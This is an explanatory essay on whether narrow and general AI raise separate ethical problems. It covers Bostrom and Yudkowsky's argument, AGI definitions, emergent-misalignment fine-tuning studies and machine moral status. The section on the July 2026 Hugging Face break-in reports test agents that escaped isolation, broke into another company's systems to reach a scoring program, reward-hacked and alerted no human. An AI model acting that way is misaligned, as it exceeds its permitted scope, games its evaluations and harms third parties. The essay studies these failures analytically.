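# The Ethics of Narrow and General AI: Whether They Are Separate Problems, and Whether Practice-Focused Ethics Can Handle Long-Term Concerns

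## What narrow AI, general AI and practice-focused ethics mean

The ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) is a young branch of applied ethics. It covers how people should build, use and control machines that behave intelligently, and whether people could ever owe anything to those machines. Many writers sort its problems by how much a machine can do. They associate bias, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions with systems that do one task, and other worries, up to human extinction, with systems that could do most of what a person can.

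A bank might score loan applications with a statistical model that a supplier fitted to the records of past borrowers. The model turns an applicant's income, debts and repayment history into a number, and the bank lends to anyone who scores above a cut-off. The model does nothing else. The same bank might also use an AI agent in its back office. The agent reads e-mail, opens spreadsheets, fills in forms and writes letters, and it will attempt almost any job that a manager types in.

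General AI is still an attempt. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the company's own test results for it. The model scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which the Chinese technology writer 吴 (2026) describes in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* as closer to real office work.

The bank has to answer different questions about the two systems:

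| Topic | Loan-scoring model | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Do men and women with the same finances get the same score? | Does the agent treat people equally in every task that affects them, from ranking job applicants to answering complaints? |
| Reasons | Can a refused applicant find out why, and contest the refusal? | Can anyone reconstruct why the agent took a long series of steps? |
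| Privacy | Which personal data may the bank feed into the score? | Which files and mailboxes may the agent open? |
| Responsibility | Does the bank or its supplier answer for a wrong score? | Who answers for a harmful act: the developer, the bank, or the employee who typed the request? |
| Permission | Hardly arises, since the model only returns a number | What may the agent do without asking first? |
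| Misuse | Could the bank use the score to shut out a group on purpose? | Could an employee or an intruder turn the agent to fraud? |
| Jobs | What becomes of loan officers? | What becomes of office work in general? |
| Other agents | Does not arise | How should the agent identify itself to other firms' agents, and what if they collude? |

The loan questions are familiar. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) gives a typical example of AI bias, in which a system refuses women the credit card limits it would grant men with identical qualifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* adds that machine-learning systems are usually opaque even to experts, so there may be nobody who can explain to an applicant why they were refused. Most of the agent questions come from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment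 and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which lists liability, monitoring, permitted actions and identification among the issues that rules for agents must settle.

The columns overlap, because a manager can tell the agent to rank loan applications, and then every question about the loan model applies to the agent too. The agent raises further questions because it acts instead of only advising, and because nobody fixed its job in advance. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations* (Hanssen and Nichele, 2019) sensibly proposes restricting applications rather than methods, just as governments regulate financial companies but not spreadsheets. That works for the loan model, which has one application, but it is harder to apply to the agent, which has as many as its users can think up. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky based a well-known argument for a separate ethics of general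 AI on much the same observation.

### Narrow, general and general-purpose

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or domain. Hanssen and Nichele call it "weak AI", another common name. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical sign of narrowness: if the context or task changes a little, a person generally has to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works as well again. The loan model is an example, since a bank that moves from mortgages into farm credit will need to fit a new one.

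General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can learn and act across most domains about as well as a human or better. The philosopher Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Breadth and level of ability are easily confused. Musser distinguishes them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* by noting that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general.

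A general-purpose model is a present-day model, such as a large language model, that people can use for many purposes its makers did not specify. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The office agent is also a system, because it combines a general-purpose model with software that lets it plan and carry out actions.

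Whether a general-purpose model already counts as general AI depends on the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as 吴 reports it, defines general AI in economic terms, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological standard, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits human cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that underlies many modern intelligence tests, and scores each out of ten. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

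A system could meet one of these two standards and fail the other. One that did most paid work better than people do, but kept no memory of last week except in notes, might meet OpenAI's standard but would fail that of Hendrycks and colleagues. A system with the all-round mind of a well-educated adult but no trade would meet the second standard and fail OpenAI's, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, prefers a third definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this definition is not really general because it leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion.

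The AGI Society notes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, so no experiment can settle whether a system qualifies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", but he didn't give a definition of AGI or a threshold for reaching it.

Some researchers use graded scales instead of a single line between narrow and general AI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) summarises Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, which grades a system on how well it performs against humans and on the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has a scale for generality alone. Its upper steps run from success in several different kinds of task, through success in most human cognitive domains, to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

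This choice matters a lot for ethics. If the bar for generality is low, general AI is already at work in offices and its ethics belongs to the ethics of present practice, but if the bar is high, general AI is something nobody can yet inspect. If generality comes in degrees, anyone who thinks general AI needs its own ethics should be able to say roughly at what degree that need begins. Policymakers face a similar difficulty. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), they struggle to write effective rules while the concept has so little empirical grounding.

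### Ethics in practice and ethics in advance

Practice-focused ethics is ethical work on systems that people use or are about to use. Its methods are assessment, audit, design changes, professional rules and redress. For the loan model, an auditor might compare the scores of men and women with similar finances, a designer might remove an input that stands in for sex, and the bank might give refused applicants reasons and a way to appeal.

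Practice-focused AI ethics has precedents in older fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that technology assessment has been a standard field since the advent of nuclear power, and that computing already had its own professional ethics. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, well-being and accountability. An assessor can look for most of these in a particular system.

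Anticipatory ethics identifies the problems of a technology before anyone deploys it, in order to shape the design. Hanssen and Nichele cite the Human Genome Project in the United States as a precedent. The project gave prominence to research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genomics while the uses of the science were still very uncertain. Researchers later applied the approach to nanotechnology and synthetic biology. After 2010, much of this work came together in Europe under the name "responsible research and innovation".

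The two kinds of work differ mainly in their evidence. Someone who audits the loan model can draw on the model, the bank's records and the refused applicants, while someone who thinks about superintelligence has to rely on arguments, analogies and whatever can be learned from present systems. A company that tests a new model a month before release, and changes it in response, is doing some of each.

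### How two literatures grew up

Concern about general AI is older than most of the technology. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of the later work on advanced AI is about that condition.

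That work was slow to arrive. Musser reports that in the 1990s, a lean period for AI, the researcher Ben Goertzel found that people who talked about building real thinking machines were seen as cranks. Bostrom published a paper on the ethics of advanced AI in 2003 and the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) dates the phrase "AI safety" to about when the book came out, and ties it to the fear that an advanced AI would develop an agenda of its own and destroy civilisation. In 2016, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the fear into a set of engineering problems, including unwanted side effects, the supervision of systems too complex for people to check step by step, and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted.

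Over the same decade, another literature grew out of existing uses of AI. As police forces, lenders and employers adopted machine learning, ethicists and social researchers warned about bias in the results. By 2018 these researchers had their own conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They also explained failures differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that encode old inequities and spread them.

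"AI ethics" and "AI safety" have since become the names of two research communities. The first is known mainly for work on present harms, and the second for work on advanced AI and existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). The names are a little misleading, because philosophers who write about superintelligence are also doing AI ethics in the ordinary sense, and an engineer who stops a loan model from leaking data is also making AI safer.

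Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the communities as overlapping, and they do, but only slightly. Among 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, Roytburg and Miller classed 2,959 as purely ethics, 2,874 as purely safety and only 609 as mixed. They sorted the papers by keywords, so the count partly reflects vocabulary, since two groups can study the same fault under different names. Not everyone in public debate belongs to one camp or the other, and *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) finds a range of competing voices. Still, relations between the two research communities have at times been openly hostile.

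Official bodies have begun to divide the work in a similar way. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel.

### Two questions

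In 2019, Hanssen and Nichele called for a proper separation of debates about AGI from debates about weak AI. They thought the AGI debates were based largely on speculation and hype, and could overshadow pressing questions about systems already in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a similar attitude among critics of the superintelligence literature, who want an ethics for the "small" problems of actual AI and see less need for the "big ethics" of existential risk. Someone with the opposite priorities, who ranks existential risk above everything else, could also favor the separation.

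Others doubt that the line is in the right place. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" both for kinds of issue and for groups of researchers, and the two terms are ambiguous in other ways too. If so, the problems may seem further apart than they are because different groups of people study them.

The first question is whether the ethics of narrow and general AI are separate sets of problems. The second is whether an ethics built for present practice can handle long-term concerns, meaning concerns about much more capable AI or about effects that last for generations.

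Whether narrow and general AI raise separate ethical problems is independent of whether practice-focused ethics can handle long-term concerns. Bias in a loan model and loss of control over a superintelligence might be the same kind of problem, a system that pursues the wrong target, and still call for methods that no auditor has today. Or they might be quite different problems that the same liability rules, testing requirements and incident reports could help with.

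## Why a general system is said to need a different ethics from a narrow one

The best-known argument that general AI needs its own ethics starts with narrow AI. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky first consider when a machine raises any new ethical question. In their view, a robot arm that must not crush bystanders poses a new programming problem but is no more morally fraught than a sofa that must not catch fire. A new ethical question arises when a program takes over thinking that people used to do and that affects other people, such as deciding who gets a mortgage. The program then "inherits the social requirements" of the job.

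### What a narrow system inherits

The requirements for a narrow system are ones people already place on each other. A loan officer who rejects an applicant should be able to explain why, so a program that does the same work should be transparent. Courts follow precedent, even though an engineer may find it perverse to tie the future to the past when technology keeps improving, because people can only write contracts if they know how a court will read them. A program that governs people should be predictable to them for the same reason. Someone who screens airline luggage should be hard to fool, so a vision system that looks for bombs has to withstand people who search for a shape that will keep it from detecting a pistol packed alongside.

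Someone also has to answer for mistakes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that bureaucrats already protect themselves with procedures that spread blame so widely that nobody is held responsible, and a program's impartial verdict could protect them even better. Giving an official the power to override the program may not help much, because an official who would be blamed for a bad override is safer letting the program's decision stand.

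All of these requirements come from the role, not from the program's narrowness, so the office agent must meet them too whenever it ranks loan applications. The argument from generality can therefore show, at most, that general AI needs something in addition to the ethics of narrow systems, not in place of it.

### From the toaster to the general system

The extra part comes from a comparison of three machines. The designer of a toaster pictures how a heating element will heat a slice of bread. The toaster's purpose exists only in the designer's head. If someone puts a cloth in the toaster, it may catch fire, because nobody pictured that situation when designing it. Engineers make a nuclear reactor safe in the same way on a larger scale, by listing what could go wrong inside it, such as a valve failing or the core heating up, and making each failure survivable.

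Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, didn't fit this pattern. Chess has far too many positions for Deep Blue's programmers to have stored a good move for each one. If they had chosen the moves themselves, the machine would have played no better than they did, and they could not have beaten Kasparov. So they gave up being able to predict its moves, but they were still justifiably confident that the moves would lead towards positions that the rules of chess count as won. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this criterion "non-local" because it depends on a move's distant results rather than on the move itself.

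A general system also lacks a fixed domain. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can learn to do both by watching them. People have walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors had to survive in a vacuum. The designers of a system with that range cannot list every situation it will face, and there may be no way to define good behaviour by the acts themselves that holds in all of them. They would then have to specify it by its results, as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". This works only if the system, unlike a toaster, calculates the consequences of its actions.

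Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the designers of a general system to an engineer who doesn't know how a new airplane will fly, whether by flapping its wings or by filling itself with helium, but who promises that the design is very, very safe. They admit that this sounds bad, but find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence. An inspector might confirm that the system searches for solutions people would call ethical, and still be unable to predict which solution it will find. The inspector can't rely on hope and needs a procedure that would not pass an unsafe system.

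They draw three conclusions:

- Even if the programmers do everything right, nobody may be able to predict what the system will do in a particular case, apart from the fact that it will be safe.
- Verifying safety becomes harder, because inspectors must verify what the system is trying to do. They cannot check its behaviour in every setting.
- Engineers must treat ethical thinking itself as something to build.

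### Kind or degree?

Deep Blue makes it hard to draw a clean line between narrow and general AI. It could only play chess, yet its programmers could not predict its moves. Similarly, nobody wrote the rule that a loan model learns from past borrowers. The loss of local specification therefore began with narrow systems, well before general AI.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are inconsistent about where the difference lies. They call designing for thousands of unforeseen contexts a "qualitatively different problem" from designing domain-specific AI. But in their conclusions, they contrast AI with "noncognitive technologies" such as power plants, and say that the contrast applies "especially" to AGI. On that wording, a narrow system such as Deep Blue already differs from those technologies in the relevant way, and a general system differs more.

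Deep Blue's programmers did have two advantages, though. The machine could only make legal chess moves, so the worst it could do was lose a game. The rules of chess also define winning exactly, so the programmers could write the goal down completely. The office agent's programmers have neither advantage. The agent can send a letter, delete a file or pay an invoice, and no rulebook defines "not harmful to humans".

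Both of these are matters of degree. An agent that may only draft letters has fewer possible actions than one that may also send them. But a difference of degree can still force a change of method. Inspectors can check ten settings one at a time, and with enough effort ten thousand. Once they cannot even list the settings, they have to rely on some property of the system that holds across all of them, and its goal is the obvious candidate. The point at which the method has to change depends on how open-ended the system's actions are, not on whether it matches people in most domains. An office agent built on today's models may therefore need the new method long before anyone agrees to call it general AI.

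The weakest step in the argument is the move from "no local rule captures good behaviour" to "specify good behaviour by its consequences", because local rules can still exclude a great deal of bad behaviour. A bank can forbid its AI agent to pay anyone without approval, just as it forbids its human staff, whose work is also open-ended. Verification is also harder than the chapter suggests. Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture a designer who writes down a goal that others can inspect, but developers of large language models mostly train them on examples and rewards instead. This leaves no written goal to check, and whatever aims a model has are those that training happened to produce.

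### Hanssen and Nichele's case for keeping the debates apart

Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Hanssen and Nichele treat general AI separately, but they do so because they think its problems are remote, not because its problems are harder. They cite the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who disagree about much else but agreed that common-sense reasoning "remains fundamentally unsolved". Hanssen and Nichele add that no scientific theory explains how a machine could achieve it. They therefore class all AI of 2019 and the near future as weak AI, and regard superintelligence as unforeseeable. They also fear that talk of worst cases will undermine public trust in useful narrow systems.

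This premise is outdated because it allows only for programs that learn one task and machines that can learn any intellectual task, and general-purpose models now fall between the two. People already use these models in settings that their makers never listed. The argument from generality requires only this, whether or not the models have common sense.

Hanssen and Nichele's other distinctions have lasted better. In symbolic AI, programmers write knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, so if a program ties "nurse" to "female", someone can find the fault and correct it. In connectionist AI, a network of simple units learns from data, and a similar bias may be hidden in the network. Hanssen and Nichele also separate the training algorithm from the data and the trained model, and call the data the "sole source of bias". This is an overstatement, because developers also choose what a model should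 predict, and a poor choice can disadvantage a group even if the records are accurate. They also distinguish machines from people, because although both may be opaque, the law can hold a person to account.

These distinctions weaken the case for a single major division between narrow and general AI. If a rule-based program and a neural network raise such different problems, narrow AI already includes several kinds of case, and the line between weak AI and AGI is only one of several that an ethicist has to draw.

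### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on real models now bear on the claim that generality makes behaviour hard to foresee. Most use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The examples were all about programming, yet the model began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call "emergent misalignment". It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

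Training a code-completion program on the same examples would only have taught it to write bad code. In a general-purpose model, a fault in one domain can appear in others, so a developer who checks only the domain that changed may miss the damage.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then gave each model 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than absurd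 ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading through the training data.

Later work found the effect to be real but patchy. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

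Here $r$ is the rate of the bad behaviour. A model that discriminated in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards would score 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes need some caution, because Ministral also lost general ability, which can look like misalignment, and the fine-tuning method may have reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture.

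Training on insecure code, the original recipe, did surprisingly little in that study. The models scored zero on the eight questions that Betley's team had made standard, although their discrimination score rose by 0.18. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work on two older families of models, in which insecure code produced the effect only in versions specialised for coding.

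Misalignment is also hard to measure. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged them and how they treated borderline scores. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material, and found misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and in 4.52% after training on toilet humour. Some of the effect may therefore be a general disturbance from strange training data, so it would be rash to infer that a model has picked up a malicious aim.

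The effect can also be reversed quickly. Wang and colleagues used 200 good examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that about 40 were enough to restore one mid-sized model. These results are reassuring about repairing the fault once someone has noticed it.

Newer evidence partly contradicts Bostrom and Yudkowsky's first conclusion, which concerned unpredictability. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity, before any fine-tuning. The closer a prompt lay to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This figure is slightly inflated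 because it uses the best-performing layer of each network, but the pattern held across many layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its later scores on particular questions.

A forecast of which prompts will produce bad outputs contains much less information than a forecast of the outputs themselves. But it is more than the airplane engineer had, and it doesn't require a theory of the model's goals.

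Other experiments come closer to the inspection of aims that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. But one such pattern may not work on every model. Li and colleagues derived a similar correction from a model trained on insecure code and applied it to one trained on bad medical advice, and the misalignment got worse.

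These experimenters all supplied strange or faulty data on purpose, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky's first conclusion concerns programmers who do everything right. The experiments show that domains are connected inside a general-purpose model, but not that careful developers will end up with a misaligned one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data, and gained access to private records and code. OpenAI had not foreseen this. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given security flaw, on tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

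The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. A "motive" here is a reason that appears in that written reasoning.

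The investigators had AI tools classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scoring program, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60%, the main motive was to understand or reach the scoring program, and for roughly 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but their reasoning shows they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

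The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to e-mail a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering. None alerted a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it.

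This is strong evidence for Bostrom and Yudkowsky's second conclusion. The task was narrow, the rule was clear, and the agents stated the rule correctly in their reasoning, but OpenAI did not know what they would pursue when the rule and the score conflicted. The incident also complicates the third conclusion, about building ethical thinking. Some of the agents showed ethical thinking in the sense that they identified the problem in writing, but this rarely changed what they did, so an engineer who teaches a system to recognise wrongdoing must also get it to act on that recognition.

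The incident is weaker evidence that general AI has a fault of its own. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one earlier task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the hidden original instead, and the training process rewarded it. This is reward hacking, which narrow systems also do. A chess program with the same fault might find a bug in how its games are scored, while these agents had broad enough skills to find another company's servers. Generality changed how far the effects of the fault could spread, and therefore who could be harmed.

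The motives support only limited conclusions. One research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. METR did not have time to check the motive labels carefully. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, for much of its reading, and could not rule out that this model had misled it. It also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The motives it found were about passing a test, and none suggests a wish to harm people.

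The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to routinely investigate serious incidents to establish which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. These investigations would verify a system's goals after the damage, which is much easier than verifying them beforehand.

### Restriction, monitoring and testing

Bostrom and Yudkowsky were looking for a guarantee that a general system would be safe. Most technologies are used without such a guarantee, which raises the question of whether ordinary precautions could be enough without anyone verifying the system's aims.

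Restricting use is the most direct option, because it makes a general system more like a narrow one. If the office agent can read invoices but cannot pay them, the bank does not need to know what it would do with the money. But the isolation of the agents in July was also a restriction, and they got around it. A restriction that stops a system from straying by accident may not stop one that looks for gaps. How well a restriction works therefore depends partly on what the system is trying to do, so the bank still needs to know something about that.

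Softer measures can also have large effects. OpenAI found after the incident that running a model with the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested. These results are impressive for methods that don't verify a model's aims. But OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong when it got them, and a warning only helps if people act on it. According to METR, heavy activity by agents caused an outage on July 4 and set off a security investigation, OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face was under way by July 11.

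Statistical testing justified confidence in Deep Blue because a long record of wins is good evidence about the next game. A general system's test record is good evidence only about situations like those in the test. In the July incident, the agents were also trying to fool the test itself. A score is evidence of safety only if the system didn't cheat to get it, so here too the inspector needs some independent evidence about the system's aims.

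The precautions may well be enough for a bank with an office agent. The bank can limit the agent to a short list of actions, require a person to approve payments, and keep a log that somebody reads. Each extra permission makes the agent more useful but also makes the bank rely more on the agent's goals.

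## Moral status, unfamiliar minds and human extinction as questions for general AI alone

Machine moral status, minds unlike any human's, and human extinction most make the ethics of general AI look like a separate subject, because they hardly come up for a loan model. A bank puts limits, approvals and logs around its office agent to protect people from it. In relying on these controls, the bank leaves aside whether anyone could wrong the agent itself, and assumes that a bank could survive the worst the agent could do. Writers on general AI have questioned both the omission and the assumption.

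### What the AGI literature was about

In May 2019, Ross Graham collected 81 articles and books on the ethics of AGI to see where technical and philosophical authors agreed. Graham used the databases where each group would probably start a search: Engineering Village for computer scientists, engineers and physicists, and PhilPapers for philosophers and scholars in neighbouring fields. Of the texts, 38 appeared only in Engineering Village, 39 only in PhilPapers, and four in both. Graham labelled every passage that took an ethical position, merged the labels into broader debates, and reported the seven that seemed most significant. Graham counted a text towards a theme if it contained at least a paragraph advocating the relevant view.

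The two groups largely agreed on four of the seven. Both treated existential risk as the central problem and thought its scale should count for more than its likelihood. Both stressed duties to future people, since extinction would prevent all later lives. Both thought consciousness mattered because a conscious AGI might be responsible for what it does and might suffer. Graham attributes this agreement to shared ignorance, because neither group could say what consciousness is. Both also wondered whether people who merged with machines would still be human.

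They disagreed on the other three:

| Debate | Technical texts | Philosophical texts |
|---|---|---|
| Who should govern AGI? | Mainly technical experts, since politicians know too little and react to short-term fears | A wider public, partly because nobody can be an expert on a machine that does not exist |
| Could an AGI discover moral facts? | Probably, since human societies already converge on some basic rules | Doubtful, and a risky goal to give a machine |
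| Should an AGI follow fixed moral rules? | More sympathetic, since rules might at least exclude the worst outcomes | More sceptical, since a clever machine would find the loopholes |

The question about moral facts concerns moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. G. G. Worley, one of the sceptics, worried about what a machine built to assume moral realism might do if realism is false. It might have nothing to guide it when human values conflict, or it might treat an arbitrary moral claim as a fact.

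The technical authors were friendlier than the philosophers to deontology, which bases ethics on rules and duties. This surprised Graham, who had expected them to prefer its best-known rival, utilitarianism, because it involves calculation. Utilitarianism judges acts by how much well-being they produce, and both groups criticised it at length. Graham thinks the technical authors favoured deontology because engineers trust machines to follow rules, which is plausible but untested.

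The study shows that AGI ethics had its own set of debates by 2019. Bias and privacy, which are standard topics in narrow AI ethics, are not among the seven debates. But Graham searched for texts that mentioned AGI, superintelligence or similar terms, so a paper on unfair loan scores was unlikely to be included. The result therefore describes which questions people discussed in connection with AGI, but doesn't establish whether only AGI raises them. The division into two groups is also rough because it is based on databases rather than professions, and Graham quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in both groups.

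### When a machine would count morally

Bostrom and Yudkowsky take their definition of moral status from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are wrong for its own sake. A rock has no moral status, so anyone may crush it. A laptop has none either, and smashing a neighbour's laptop is wrong only because of what it does to the neighbour.

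They consider two properties that might give a machine moral status. Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, such as pain. Sapience is a set of abilities associated with higher intelligence, including self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons. On a common view, many animals are sentient and so have some moral status, while humans are also sapient and have more. This view does not easily account for the status of human infants, who are not yet sapient, or great apes, who may be partly sapient. Some philosophers therefore add other grounds for moral status, such as belonging to a kind of being that is normally sapient.

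On this account, hurting a sentient AI would be wrong without a strong reason, just as hurting a mouse is, even if the AI had no language. An AI that was both sentient and as sapient as a normal adult would have the same moral status as a person. Bostrom and Yudkowsky support this with two principles about beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** a difference in what the two beings are made of does not affect their moral status.
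- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** a difference in how they came into existence does not affect it either.

They argue that ranking minds by what they are made of would resemble racism, since being silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour does. They support the principle about origins by pointing out that even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other. Origins can still create special duties. Parents owe their own child things they don't owe other children, and the makers of an AI with moral status might similarly owe it more than strangers would.

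Both principles apply only if the two beings have the same experience, and they leave open whether a computer can have any. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can feel can therefore accept both principles and still conclude that no computer has moral status.

The case for moral status based on sentience does not depend on generality. A mouse has a narrow range of skills, and a sentient AI could have a narrower one. Conversely, a general system might feel nothing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider a machine that reasons and behaves like a person but has no experiences, and they leave open whether it would have any moral status. Sapience connects moral status to generality. A system that can reflect on itself and respond to reasons on many subjects probably needs broad abilities, so a machine with the full standing of a person would probably be general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy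 similarly discusses AI systems as subjects under different headings from superintelligence.

### A prison sentence for a mind that can be copied

If the two principles are right, many questions about artificial minds have familiar answers, because people should treat an artificial mind as they would treat a natural mind just like it. But there may be no such natural mind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's main example is an "upload", a hypothetical program made by scanning a brain in fine detail and reproducing its workings on a computer. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than the original brain would have about 17 minutes of experience every second.

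Suppose a court sentences this upload to four years in prison for fraud. If the court means calendar years, the upload will experience 4,000 years of confinement. If it means years as the upload experiences them, the sentence will be over in about 35 hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, without arguing for it, the principle that experienced time is what counts wherever the length of an experience matters morally. This seems right for the severity of the punishment. But prison also protects the public, who live in calendar time and would be protected for only about 35 hours if the sentence were measured in experienced time.

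The judge can serve both purposes with one sentence length when the prisoner is human, because the prisoner and the public experience time at the same rate, but has to consider each purpose separately for the upload. The court could slow the program to human speed, so that the upload and the public would both experience four years, but it would then have to decide whether slowing a mind down is a further punishment.

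Copying makes the case harder. Suppose the upload copied itself after the fraud and before its arrest. Each copy remembers committing the crime and has the same character, so each might do it again. Imprisoning only the original would leave copies free that are just as likely to reoffend, but imprisoning them all would punish minds that did not exist when the crime took place. The non-discrimination principles are little help because they require the court to treat the upload as it would treat a human in the same position, and no human has ever been in that position.

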